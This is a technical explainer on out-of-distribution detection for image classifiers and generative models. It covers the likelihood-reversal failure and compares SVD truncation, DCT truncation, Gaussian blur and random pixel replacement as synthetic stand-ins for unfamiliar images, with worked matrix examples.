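# Perturbed images as stand-ins for out-of-distribution data: SVD truncation, frequency truncation, Gaussian blur and random pixel replacement

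## Why detectors need stand-ins for unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system comes from the same source as the system's training data. If it does, it is in-distribution; otherwise it is OOD, and the detector should flag it. The designer of an image detector usually has plenty of in-distribution images but no OOD ones. One remedy is to deliberately damage training images, for example by blurring them or overwriting random pixels, and use the damaged copies as stand-ins for the unfamiliar images the detector will later receive. Researchers developed this idea mostly between 2019 and 2021, using very small images.

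The task matters because an ordinary classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes will put an eleventh kind of object into one of the ten, often with high confidence. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A program that identifies bacteria from genetic sequences will be given sequences from species missing from its training data, and it may confidently classify them as known species. The paper cites estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria still unknown.

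One way to build a detector is to train a classifier to separate OOD examples from the training data. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, object that the designer must then specify the anomalies in advance. This is a serious flaw when anomalies are rare, as with medical seizures, or when an adversary creates them.

### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

Most detectors give each image a single score for how familiar it is and flag the image if the score falls below a threshold. (Some score unfamiliarity instead and flag images above the threshold.) The designer can set the threshold using only in-distribution images, for instance so that 95% of them score above it.

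Two metrics recur in this literature. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random in-distribution image scores as more familiar than a random OOD image. Suppose three in-distribution images score 9, 6 and 4, and two OOD images score 5 and 2. The in-distribution image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all except 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. AUROC is a convenient summary because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but deploying a detector requires choosing one.

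The other metric, TNR at 95% TPR (true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate), is the share of OOD images rejected when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution images pass. With 20 in-distribution images, the threshold is set so that 19 pass. If 30 out of 50 OOD images fall below it, the TNR is 0.60. Chance level is 0.05, since a detector that passes 95% of all images at random rejects 5% of the OOD images. *Novelty Detection via Blurring* (Choi and Chung, 2019) reports its main results with this metric.

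Conventions differ between papers, which makes tables easy to misread. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat the OOD images as the positive class. Their AUROC means the same thing, but their strict metric is the share of ordinary images falsely flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalies, so lower is better. Their results also show that a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. A baseline that used a classifier's top class probability as its score reached an AUROC of 0.918 at telling everyday objects from house numbers, but at the strict threshold it falsely flagged 28.8% of the everyday objects.

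### Likelihood as a score

A generative model can score images without OOD data or class labels. It learns a probability density over images, and an image's likelihood is the value of that density at the image. This value is not a probability, because a density gives probabilities only when integrated over a region. Training aims to maximize the average log-likelihood of the training images. This suggests that images unlike these should get low likelihoods, and the idea of detecting novelty this way goes back at least to Christopher Bishop in 1994.

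Three models come up again and again.

- PixelCNN++ is autoregressive: it predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and the log-likelihood of an image is the sum of the log-probabilities of those predictions, $\log p(x) = \sum_d \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an image into a set of hidden variables and decodes it again, and yields only a lower bound on the log-likelihood.
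- Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible function $f$ that maps images to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that the likelihood follows exactly from the density at $f(x)$ and the amount by which $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$.

Authors often convert log-likelihood to bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values in the image. Lower values mean higher likelihood. A model that treated all 256 possible values of every pixel as equally likely would score 8.

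The datasets are nearly all small benchmark collections.

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in greyscale, 28×28 pixels |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags, in the same format as MNIST |
| NotMNIST | Letters from A to J in many typefaces, in the same format |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32×32 pixels |
| SVHN | Colour photographs of house numbers, 32×32 pixels |
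| LSUN | Colour photographs of scenes, such as rooms and buildings |
| TinyImageNet | Colour photographs from 200 classes of the larger ImageNet collection, 64×64 pixels |
| CelebA | Colour photographs of celebrities' faces |

Choi and Chung shrank every image in their study to 32×32. In a phrase such as "CIFAR-10 against SVHN", the in-distribution dataset comes first. NotMNIST mostly serves as validation OOD data, a separate set of OOD images for choosing a method's settings before the final test.

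### The likelihood reversal

In October 2018 two groups reported that likelihood can fail badly as a score, and consistently in the same direction for certain pairs of datasets. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood of images outside the training set. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while SVHN images averaged 2.389. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so a model trained on images such as dogs, trucks and horses assigned clearly higher likelihood to house numbers than to new images of the kind it was trained on. Similarly, with Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, new Fashion-MNIST images averaged 2.958 and MNIST digits averaged 1.833.

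The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods sat to the right of the CIFAR-10 distribution, so a few odd images could not explain the higher average. The same thing happened with a PixelCNN (the forerunner of PixelCNN++), a VAE, and Glow models trained on CelebA and ImageNet. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 curves never crossed during training, so stopping early would not have prevented the effect. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed the result. However, a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

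Choi and colleagues found the same reversal for Glow independently, and Hendrycks and his co-authors found it for PixelCNN++ in December of that year.

Ren and colleagues supply the clearest measure of its size. They trained PixelCNN++ ten times on each of two datasets, with new random starting weights each time, and used the log-likelihood as the detector's score. In bits per dimension, where the lower number marks the higher likelihood, the results were:

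| In-distribution against OOD | In-distribution | OOD | AUROC of likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | 2.92 | 1.64 | 0.089 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 3.20 | 2.15 | 0.095 |

The gap of 1.05 bits per dimension applies to every pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32×3 = 3,072 of these values, so the gap comes to roughly 3,200 bits per image. On average, then, an SVHN image is more likely under the CIFAR-10 model than a CIFAR-10 image is, by a factor of about 2 to the power 3,200.

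Papers from 2026 still report the reversal for Glow, including Lu, Hao and Chen's *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* and Kim and Yoon's *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. With ResFlow, another flow model, Kim and Yoon got an AUROC of only 0.0256 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But ResFlow did not show the reversal for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, where likelihood alone reached 0.88 with the images enlarged to 32×32 and copied into three colour channels. The reversal therefore depends on the model and set-up as well as the pair of datasets, and CIFAR-10 against SVHN is the more reliable example.

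### Why the score cannot simply be turned around

An AUROC of 0.089 is much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It means that the likelihood ranks a random Fashion-MNIST image as more familiar than a random MNIST image in about 9 pairs out of 100. The likelihood therefore contains a good deal of information about which image is which, but it ranks them in the wrong order. Anyone who knew this beforehand could flag the images with high likelihood instead and have a detector with an AUROC of 0.911.

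A designer can't tell from the training data which kinds of OOD image a detector will meet, and a score that works for one kind can fail for another. Hendrycks and colleagues tested one PixelCNN++, trained on CIFAR-10, against several kinds. The AUROC was 0.158 for SVHN, 0.524 for CIFAR-100 (a related dataset with a hundred other classes), 0.764 for LSUN and 1.000 for pure Gaussian noise. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC for SVHN to 0.842, but lower it to 0.236 for LSUN and 0.000 for noise.

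A detector could instead flag images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. This is a reasonable approach because a sample can have a high likelihood without being typical. Choi and colleagues give the example of a bell-shaped distribution in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The density is highest at the centre, yet almost every sample lies in a thin shell at a distance of about 28 (the square root of 784) from it. A point at the centre is therefore very untypical, even though its likelihood is higher than that of practically any real sample. In Kim and Yoon's tests with ResFlow, a score based on the distance from the average training log-likelihood raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.0256 to 0.8866, but lowered it for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.6346 to 0.3633. A two-sided test cannot separate datasets whose likelihoods overlap,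 and it tends to rate OOD images as more normal than in-distribution ones when the OOD likelihoods are closer to the average.

Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed a different repair. They trained five models and subtracted the variance of the five log-likelihoods from their mean, because they expected the log-likelihoods to vary more on unfamiliar images. They reported that this score rejected SVHN, which surprised them. Ren and colleagues did not get the same result with five PixelCNN++ models. Their AUROC was 0.146 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.221 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, slightly better than plain likelihood but far below chance.

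Detectors that don't use likelihood can have the same problem. Choi and Chung tested random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to imitate a fixed random network on the training images and treats an image as unfamiliar if the imitation error is large. Trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, RND rejected 0.8% of SVHN images. Random guessing would have rejected 5%.

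### What a stand-in is for

Each of these repairs uses the training images as they are. Another option is to bring in real images from elsewhere. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained the same PixelCNN++ further on 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection scraped from the web, so that those images would get lower likelihood than CIFAR-10. The AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.158 to 0.758. This gain depends on having a large, varied collection of the right sort of image, which is easy to get for everyday photographs but may not be for medical scans or industrial parts.

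A stand-in is a training image perturbed by a simple operation and used in place of a real OOD image. It takes very little effort to produce by comparison, and it can be used in two ways.

Ren et al. train a second generative model, the background model, only on perturbed images. The perturbation should destroy what is specific to the training set, such as the shape of a shirt, and preserve general image statistics, such as the large black areas around it. The detector scores an image by the log-likelihood ratio, which is its log-likelihood under the main model minus its log-likelihood under the background model. Features that raise the likelihood equally under both models, as the black areas should, cancel out.

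Choi and Chung instead train the detector itself to separate the original images from blurred copies. They had noticed that blurring could cause the same error as SVHN. An RND detector trained on CIFAR-10 gave blurred CIFAR-10 images higher confidence than the sharp originals, and so did a model related to the VAE. A designer can therefore produce examples of this error by blurring the original images, without knowing about SVHN in advance.

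Only some kinds of damage produce useful stand-ins, however. Hendrycks and his co-authors also tried training a classifier with noise-distorted images as examples of outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise, and it detected new kinds of OOD image no better than before.

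## Removing detail: SVD truncation, frequency truncation and Gaussian blur

SVD truncation, frequency truncation and Gaussian blur remove detail from an image, while random pixel replacement adds noise. Choi and Chung call the first three blurring, and they trained detectors of the same design with each. The detectors performed quite differently, so the three operations differ in important ways despite the shared name.

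All three methods treat an image as a weighted sum of simple patterns, then shrink or delete some of the weights. SVD truncation derives the patterns from each image, while frequency truncation and Gaussian blur use the same set of waves for every image. Most of the practical differences between the methods follow from whether the patterns depend on the image.

Two tiny greyscale images are enough to show them. Each has 4×4 pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. $S$ has vertical stripes and $L$ has a diagonal line:

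$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&1\\0&1&0&1\\0&1&0&1\\0&1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

### SVD truncation

A greyscale image is already a matrix, with one number per pixel. A colour image consists of three matrices, or channels, for red, green and blue, and Choi and Chung process each channel separately. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any such matrix $X$ as a sum:

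$$X = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \sigma_t\, u_t v_t^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_N > 0.$$

Here $u_t$ is a vector with one entry for each row of the image, and $v_t$ is a vector with one entry for each column. All these vectors have length 1, the $u$'s are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $v$'s. The weight $\sigma_t$ is the $t$-th singular value, and $N$, the number of non-zero singular values, is the rank of the matrix.

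The pattern $u_t v_t^\top$ has the value $u_t(i)\,v_t(j)$ at row $i$ and column $j$, so every row is a multiple of $v_t$. It looks something like tartan, with horizontal and vertical bands that combine where they cross.

SVD truncation drops the $K$ terms with the smallest non-zero singular values and keeps the rest:

$$X_{\text{trunc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{N-K} \sigma_t\, u_t v_t^\top.$$

The patterns are perpendicular to each other when treated as long lists of pixel values, so the squared pixel values of the image add up to $\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_N^2$. Dropping term $t$ therefore adds exactly $\sigma_t^2$ to the total squared difference from the original.

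No other matrix of the same rank (or lower) comes closer to the original by this measure. Linear algebra textbooks call this the Eckart–Young theorem, and the proof is short. Let $r = N - K$ be the number of terms that remain. The rows of any matrix of rank $r$ lie in some $r$-dimensional space, and we can describe this space by $r$ perpendicular unit vectors $w_1, \dots, w_r$. For a given space, the closest matrix to $X$ comes from projecting each row of $X$ onto it. The projection captures this much of the total squared pixel value:

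$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} \lVert X w_i \rVert^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \sigma_t^2\, c_t, \qquad c_t = \sum_{i=1}^{r} (v_t \cdot w_i)^2.$$

Each $c_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to at most $r$. The sum of the squared singular values weighted by $c_t$ is therefore largest when the $r$ largest singular values get weight 1 and the rest get 0. Choosing $w_i = v_i$ achieves this and gives the truncated SVD.

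To show that blurring can make images look more familiar to a detector, Choi and Chung used $K = 28$ on CIFAR-10. A full-rank 32×32 channel has 32 non-zero singular values, so only four terms remain, and every row of the damaged channel is a mixture of the same four row profiles. A 32×32 matrix of rank 4 has $4 \times (32 + 32 - 4) = 240$ free parameters, compared with 1,024 for the original channel.

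$K$ counts only non-zero singular values, so the same $K$ does more damage to a channel of lower rank. An MNIST image is 28 pixels wide, but the rows and columns around the digit are empty, so its rank is below 28 and $K = 28$ would erase it completely. Choi and Chung didn't have this problem because they used colour photographs, which usually have full or nearly full rank.

The four rows of the test image $S$ are identical, so $S$ is a column of ones multiplied by the row $(0, 1, 0, 1)$. It has rank 1, and its only nonzero singular value is $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83. If we keep one term, we get $S$ back unchanged, even though its stripes are the finest that a grid of pixels can hold and any ordinary blur would wipe them out. Similarly, a 32×32 checkerboard whose squares are one pixel wide has rank 2, so truncating it to four terms would leave it unchanged.

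The diagonal line is the opposite case. $L$ has four singular values, all equal to 1, so there is no smallest one to drop. There isn't even a unique set of patterns, because for any four perpendicular unit vectors $q_1, \dots, q_4$ we have

$$L = q_1 q_1^\top + q_2 q_2^\top + q_3 q_3^\top + q_4 q_4^\top.$$

If we keep one term, $q_1 = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ gives a black image with one white pixel in the corner, and $q_1 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ gives a uniform grey of 0.25. The total squared difference from $L$ is 3 in both cases, so both are best rank-1 approximations, and which one a program returns depends on how its algorithm handles ties. Photographs will hardly ever have exact ties, but if the singular values on either side of the cut-off are nearly equal, a slight change in the pixels can change which of the two patterns is kept.

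A diagonal line across a 32×32 image has 32 equal singular values, so keeping four SVD terms preserves 12.5% of its total squared pixel value, compared with 100% for a vertical line in an image of the same size.

SVD truncation preserves large diagonal shapes much better than thin diagonal details. For example, a 32×32 image that is white on and below the diagonal and black above it also has full rank, but its singular values fall off quickly. The first four are about 20.7, 6.9, 4.1 and 3.0, and their squares make up 95% of the sum of all the squared singular values. An image rebuilt from these four terms therefore keeps the broad division into a white half and a black half, and loses mostly the sharpness of the boundary.

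### Frequency truncation

Frequency truncation describes the image as a sum of waves, using the discrete cosine transform (DCT), the same transform that the JPEG format applies to small blocks of a picture. For an $n \times n$ channel with pixel values $x_{ij}$, numbering rows and columns from 0, the DCT gives $n^2$ coefficients:

$$C_{kl} = \alpha_k \alpha_l \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} x_{ij} \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2i+1)k}{2n}\right) \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2j+1)l}{2n}\right),$$

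where $\alpha_0 = \sqrt{1/n}$ and every other $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{2/n}$. The index $k$ counts the half-waves that fit between the top and bottom of the image, and $l$ counts those between its left and right edges. $C_{00}$ is $n$ times the average brightness. Coefficients with small $k$ and $l$ describe gradual changes across the whole image, and those with large $k$ or $l$ describe fine detail.

The inverse transform recovers the image by adding the waves back up:

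$$x_{ij} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \sum_{l=0}^{n-1} \alpha_k \alpha_l\, C_{kl} \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2i+1)k}{2n}\right) \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2j+1)l}{2n}\right).$$

With these scaling factors, the squared coefficients have the same sum as the squared pixels. Setting a coefficient to zero therefore adds exactly its square to the total squared error, just as dropping a term from the SVD adds the square of its singular value.

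There are two common rules for choosing which coefficients to set to zero. One keeps the $K$ coefficients with the largest absolute values, whatever their frequency. The other keeps the coefficients at the lowest frequencies, whatever their size, for instance all those with both $k$ and $l$ below some limit. People easily confuse the two because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so its largest coefficients are mostly at low frequencies.

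The two rules give different results on the striped image. Consider one row, $(0, 1, 0, 1)$. Its four one-dimensional DCT coefficients are about 1, −0.38, 0 and −0.92. The first reflects the average brightness. The last is almost as large in magnitude because the row switches between black and white at every pixel, much like the fastest wave. The second is not zero because the match is imperfect. The fastest wave swings further in the middle of the row than at the ends, with values of 0.38, −0.92, 0.92 and −0.38 before scaling.

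All rows of $S$ are the same, so the two-dimensional coefficients are these four numbers doubled, in the positions with $k = 0$, and zero everywhere else. Suppose we keep two of the non-zero coefficients. The largest-coefficient rule keeps the average and the fastest wave. The low-frequency rule keeps the average and the slowest wave. After transforming back, every row looks like this:

| Rule | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
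|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two largest coefficients | 0.25 | 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.75 |
| Two lowest frequencies | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The largest-coefficient rule keeps the stripes, though they are a bit uneven. The low-frequency rule replaces them with a smooth ramp from dark to light. The squared error per row is 0.15 with the largest-coefficient rule and 0.85 with the low-frequency rule. Truncation can also produce pixels brighter than white or darker than black, such as 1.10 and −0.10 here, and one has to clip these values before saving the result as an ordinary image.

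The diagonal line has four DCT coefficients equal to 1, at the positions where $k = l$, and the rest are 0. The largest-coefficient rule therefore faces a tie, as SVD truncation did. The low-frequency rule has no such problem. If we keep the coefficients with $k$ and $l$ equal to 0 or 1, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.68&0.43&0.07&-0.18\\0.43&0.32&0.18&0.07\\0.07&0.18&0.32&0.43\\-0.18&0.07&0.43&0.68 \end{pmatrix},$$

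a wide, soft band along the diagonal, brightest at the two corners. This happens to be one of the many equally good truncations of $L$ to two SVD terms as well, so on this image the two methods can give identical results. On the stripes they can't.

### Which DCT rule Choi and Chung used

Choi and Chung's paper describes its frequency truncation inconsistently. The main text describes applying the DCT to the image, discarding "low magnitude signals" and transforming back, which is the largest-coefficient rule. It reports tuning the number of discarded components, but the appendix defines $K$ for the DCT as the number of unpruned signals, which is the number kept.

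The values tested suggest that the appendix is right and the count is the number of coefficients kept. The values ranged from 4 to 28 for CIFAR-10 and CelebA. For TinyImageNet and LSUN, where each image got two damaged copies, they ranged from 20 to 32 for one copy and from 40 to 52 for the other. A 32×32 channel has 1,024 coefficients, so deleting the 28 smallest would leave a photograph practically unchanged and useless as a stand-in for out-of-distribution data. Keeping only 28, or 2.7% of them, is a serious perturbation.

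With $K = 28$, SVD truncation discards 28 of the 32 terms, while frequency truncation keeps 28 of the 1,024 DCT coefficients. Raising $K$ therefore removes more detail under SVD truncation and less under frequency truncation.

It is harder to tell whether the rule goes by size or by frequency. Choi and Chung remark that the DCT makes the search space for settings quadratic, and so much harder to optimise than the SVD. They may mean that they chose a height and a width for a rectangle of low frequencies, which would be two settings instead of one. Or they may mean only that there are far more possible values of $K$ to try, since a channel has 32 singular values but $32^2$ DCT coefficients. The appendix gives one $K$ per damaged copy, which counts against the rectangle. $K$ can't be the side of a square block of low frequencies either, since it goes up to 52 and the grid is only 32 wide. It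 could still be the number of coefficients taken in a fixed order starting from the lowest frequency, if "low magnitude" was a loose way of saying "high frequency".

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) read the paper the other way. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, they repeated the comparison of perturbations and described a DCT step that "uses only high magnitude K signals", with $K = 28$, citing Choi and Chung for it. They also took their RND code from Choi and Chung's public repository, so they weren't relying on the paper alone. The repository's README, headed *This is an official implementation of "Novelty Detection Via Blurring"*, points to a script that reruns the CIFAR-10 experiments but doesn't describe the DCT step.

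The paper's wording and this second reading both suggest that the largest-coefficient rule is probably the right one, but neither settles the matter. It is also unclear whether $K$ applies to each colour channel or to the whole image. With $K = 28$, the first would keep 84 coefficients in total and the second 28. Anyone reproducing the DCT results would do well to test these variants and report which one they used.

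### Gaussian blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights, which together form the kernel, follow a bell-shaped curve:

$$g(a, b) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\!\left(-\frac{a^2 + b^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the vertical and horizontal distances from the central pixel, and $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1. The $\sigma$ here is the standard deviation of the bell curve in pixels, and has nothing to do with the singular values $\sigma_t$. The formula splits into a factor that depends only on $a$ and a factor that depends only on $b$. Blurring in two dimensions is therefore the same as blurring every row horizontally and then every column vertically.

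To see what the blur does to detail, take a row whose brightness follows a wave, $\cos(2\pi f j)$ at pixel $j$. The frequency $f$ is in cycles per pixel, so a wave that repeats every 10 pixels has $f = 0.1$. The fastest wave that a grid of pixels can hold repeats every 2 pixels and has $f = 0.5$. The average of the two pixels at distance $b$ to the left and right of pixel $j$ is

$$\tfrac12\left[\cos(2\pi f(j-b)) + \cos(2\pi f(j+b))\right] = \cos(2\pi f b)\,\cos(2\pi f j),$$

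which is the value at pixel $j$ itself times a number that doesn't depend on $j$. Adding up the contributions from all distances gives the same wave again, with its height multiplied by

$$H(f) = \sum_b g(b) \cos(2\pi f b).$$

For an ideal Gaussian, with no pixel grid and no cut-off, the sum becomes an integral and the answer is

$$H(f) = e^{-2\pi^2 \sigma^2 f^2}.$$

This is the frequency response of the blur. It equals 1 at $f = 0$, so the blur does not change average brightness, and it falls smoothly towards 0 as the frequency increases, without ever reaching it. Doubling $\sigma$ has the same effect on a wave as doubling the wave's frequency.

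In practice the kernels are short. Choi, Yoon and colleagues used one 3 pixels wide with $\sigma = 0.8$, which works out to weights of about 0.24, 0.52 and 0.24 in each direction. This is close to the simpler kernel $(\tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac14)$, whose response is $\cos^2(\pi f)$. The table compares the height that remains of three waves:

| Wave repeats every | Ideal Gaussian, σ = 0.8 | 3 pixels wide, σ = 0.8 | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) |
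|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 4 pixels | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 2 pixels | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

Even the short kernels remove nearly all of the finest detail, but they preserve most of any feature at least 10 pixels wide. This is a fairly mild perturbation on a 32×32 image, and the outline of a horse or a truck remains easy to see.

Applying the kernel $(\tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac14)$ horizontally to the striped image removes the stripes from the interior. Each white interior pixel has two black neighbours, so its new value is $\tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5$. Each black one has two white neighbours, so its new value is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 0.5$. The border pixels depend on how we extend the image beyond its edge. If we repeat the border pixel, each row becomes $(0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75)$. If we mirror the row around its border pixel, every pixel becomes 0.5. The left and right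 columns make up half the pixels of a 4×4 image, but this choice matters much less on a 32×32 image.

The same kernel applied vertically does nothing to $S$, because every pixel has the same value as the pixels above and below it. Choi and Chung chose the height and width of their kernel independently from 1, 3 and 5 pixels, which allows nine shapes. One of these, 1×1, leaves every image unchanged, and four blur in both directions. The other four (1×3, 1×5, 3×1 and 5×1) blur in one direction only, so they destroy fine stripes that run one way and leave those that run the other way sharp. A result for "Gaussian blur" in their paper can therefore come from a kernel that most people would call a motion blur. The paper gives the kernels' shapes but no value for $\sigma$.

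The diagonal line spreads into a band when we blur it horizontally. With repeated border pixels, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.75&0.25&0&0\\0.25&0.5&0.25&0\\0&0.25&0.5&0.25\\0&0&0.25&0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The blur has changed the four singular values from all 1 to about 1, 0.85, 0.5 and 0.15. All four are still nonzero, so the rank is still 4. Blurring tends to concentrate an image in fewer SVD terms without removing any.

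If we extend the image by mirroring its pixels across each edge, a horizontal blur with a symmetric kernel also multiplies each DCT coefficient by exactly $H(l/2n)$. For a row of $S$, the coefficients 1, −0.38, 0 and −0.92 become 1, −0.33, 0 and −0.14, and the inverse DCT then gives exactly the row $(0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75)$ from above.

Gaussian blur is a gradual version of frequency truncation by the low-frequency rule. Truncation multiplies each coefficient by either 1 or 0, while the blur multiplies it by a factor that falls with frequency. The blur has two advantages for making natural-looking images. It keeps values within the original range, because a weighted average lies between its smallest and largest inputs, and it avoids the ripples that truncation leaves on both sides of a sharp edge. But it deletes less. The factors for $(\tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac14)$ are all above zero at the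 DCT's frequencies, so in principle dividing by them would recover the original image, apart from rounding losses, whereas coefficients set to zero can't be recovered this way.

### How loosely "blurring" describes SVD truncation

Blurring in the everyday sense mixes each pixel with its neighbours, but SVD truncation takes no account of which pixels are neighbours. If we shuffle the rows of a photograph, truncate the SVD and then restore the row order, we get the same result as truncating the original (setting aside ties), because shuffling the rows only reorders the entries of each $u_t$ and leaves the singular values and the $v_t$ unchanged. The same holds for columns. A Gaussian blur of the shuffled photograph would average unrelated rows, so restoring their order would not give the same image as blurring the original.

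Photographs look blurry after SVD truncation because of how they are structured. Neighbouring rows of a photograph are usually similar, so a few row profiles that vary gradually can reproduce most of it, and these take the large singular values. Fine texture differs irregularly from row to row, so it needs many terms with small singular values, which truncation drops. Images with a different structure, such as the stripes or the fine checkerboard, don't look blurry after truncation.

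SVD truncation can also preserve sharp edges in ordinary photographs. An upright white rectangle on a black background has rank 1, however sharp its edges are, so a window frame, a shelf or a level horizon can survive severe truncation almost unchanged. A circle or a tilted rectangle needs many terms, so rotating the camera by a few degrees can change how much of a scene survives. Gaussian blur with equal width in both directions, by contrast, softens an edge by about the same amount regardless of its orientation.

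Because SVD truncation chooses the patterns separately for each image, what happens to one part of an image depends on what else is in it. Truncation to one term leaves vertical stripes unchanged, and horizontal stripes too. But if we add $S$ to the same stripes turned sideways, we get a grid with the pixel values 0, 1 and 2 and singular values of about 4.83 and 0.83. Truncation to one term changes those pixel values to 0.35, 0.85 and 2.06. With Gaussian blur, blurring the sum of two images always gives the sum of the two blurred images. Frequency truncation by the low-frequency rule preserves sums in the same way, but the largest-coefficient rule does not, since its selection changes with the image. This is another reason why it matters which DCT rule Choi and Chung used. If it was the largest-coefficient rule, their frequency truncation, like SVD truncation, is not strictly a blur.

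A smaller difference is in how the methods affect brightness. Choi, Yoon and colleagues treat all these perturbations as leaving an image's overall brightness unchanged. Gaussian blur does preserve it, apart from border effects, and frequency truncation preserves it exactly as long as $C_{00}$ is kept, which is practically always the case for a photograph. SVD truncation can change it. The average brightness of the diagonal line, for example, drops from 0.25 to 0.0625 if truncation leaves a single white dot. In a typical photograph, the first term accounts for most of the brightness, so the shift should be small.

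"Low-rank approximation" would be a more accurate name for SVD truncation and would better fit Choi and Chung's purpose. They argue that detectors are vulnerable to images of low effective rank, meaning those dominated by a few large singular values. Truncating the SVD produces such images directly, with one whole number to adjust, whereas a Gaussian blur lowers the effective rank only indirectly and may leave the rank itself unchanged.

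## Adding noise: random pixel replacement

Random pixel replacement overwrites some of an image's pixel values with random numbers. The positions and the new values don't depend on what the image shows, whereas the three methods above compute their output from the image.

Ren and colleagues give the procedure as Algorithm 1 in their appendix. It needs an image written as a list of $D$ values $x_1, \dots, x_D$, a mutation rate $\mu$ between 0 and 1, and the set $\mathcal{A}$ of values a position can take. For images, $\mathcal{A}$ is the whole numbers from 0 to 255. The algorithm goes through the positions one at a time:

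1. Draw $v_d$, which is 1 with probability $\mu$ and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli variable, and it amounts to flipping a biased coin. The flips are independent of each other.
2. If $v_d = 1$, draw a new value from $\mathcal{A}$, with all values equally likely, and put it in place of $x_d$.
3. If $v_d = 0$, keep $x_d$.

Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the values 118, 120, 121 and 123. Only the second is randomly chosen for replacement, and its new random value is 9. The result is 118, 9, 121, 123, which puts a nearly black dot in a smooth gradient. Image-processing textbooks call this random-valued impulse noise.

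The idea comes from genetic mutation, in which one letter of a DNA sequence changes into another. The same algorithm works on DNA if $\mathcal{A}$ contains the letters A, C, G and T. Ren and colleagues used sequences of 250 letters, so a rate of 0.1 selects an average of 25 letters per sequence.

In DNA, this kind of noise barely changes the overall composition but breaks most of the longer patterns, which is what Ren and colleagues wanted for training a background model. If 70% of a sequence's letters are G or C, replacement at $\mu = 0.1$ lowers that share only to $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.68$. But a particular stretch of ten letters has only a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of having none selected for replacement.

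### Two versions of the rule

The paper's main text describes replacing each selected pixel value with one of the 255 other values, so the value always changes. Algorithm 1 instead draws from all 256 values, so a selected value has a 1 in 256 chance of staying the same.

Later implementations differ too. Choi, Yoon and colleagues draw the new value from the full range of 0 to 255, as in Algorithm 1. Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.utils.tensorflow.perturbation*, part of the open-source library Alibi Detect, follows the main text. It adds a random whole number from 1 to 255 to each selected value and takes the remainder after division by 256, so the value always changes. For example, 250 plus 10 becomes 4.

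For images the difference is negligible. Under Algorithm 1, a value changes with probability $\mu(1 - 1/256)$, which is 0.2988 when $\mu = 0.3$. The difference from 0.3 amounts to less than one pixel per Fashion-MNIST image on average.

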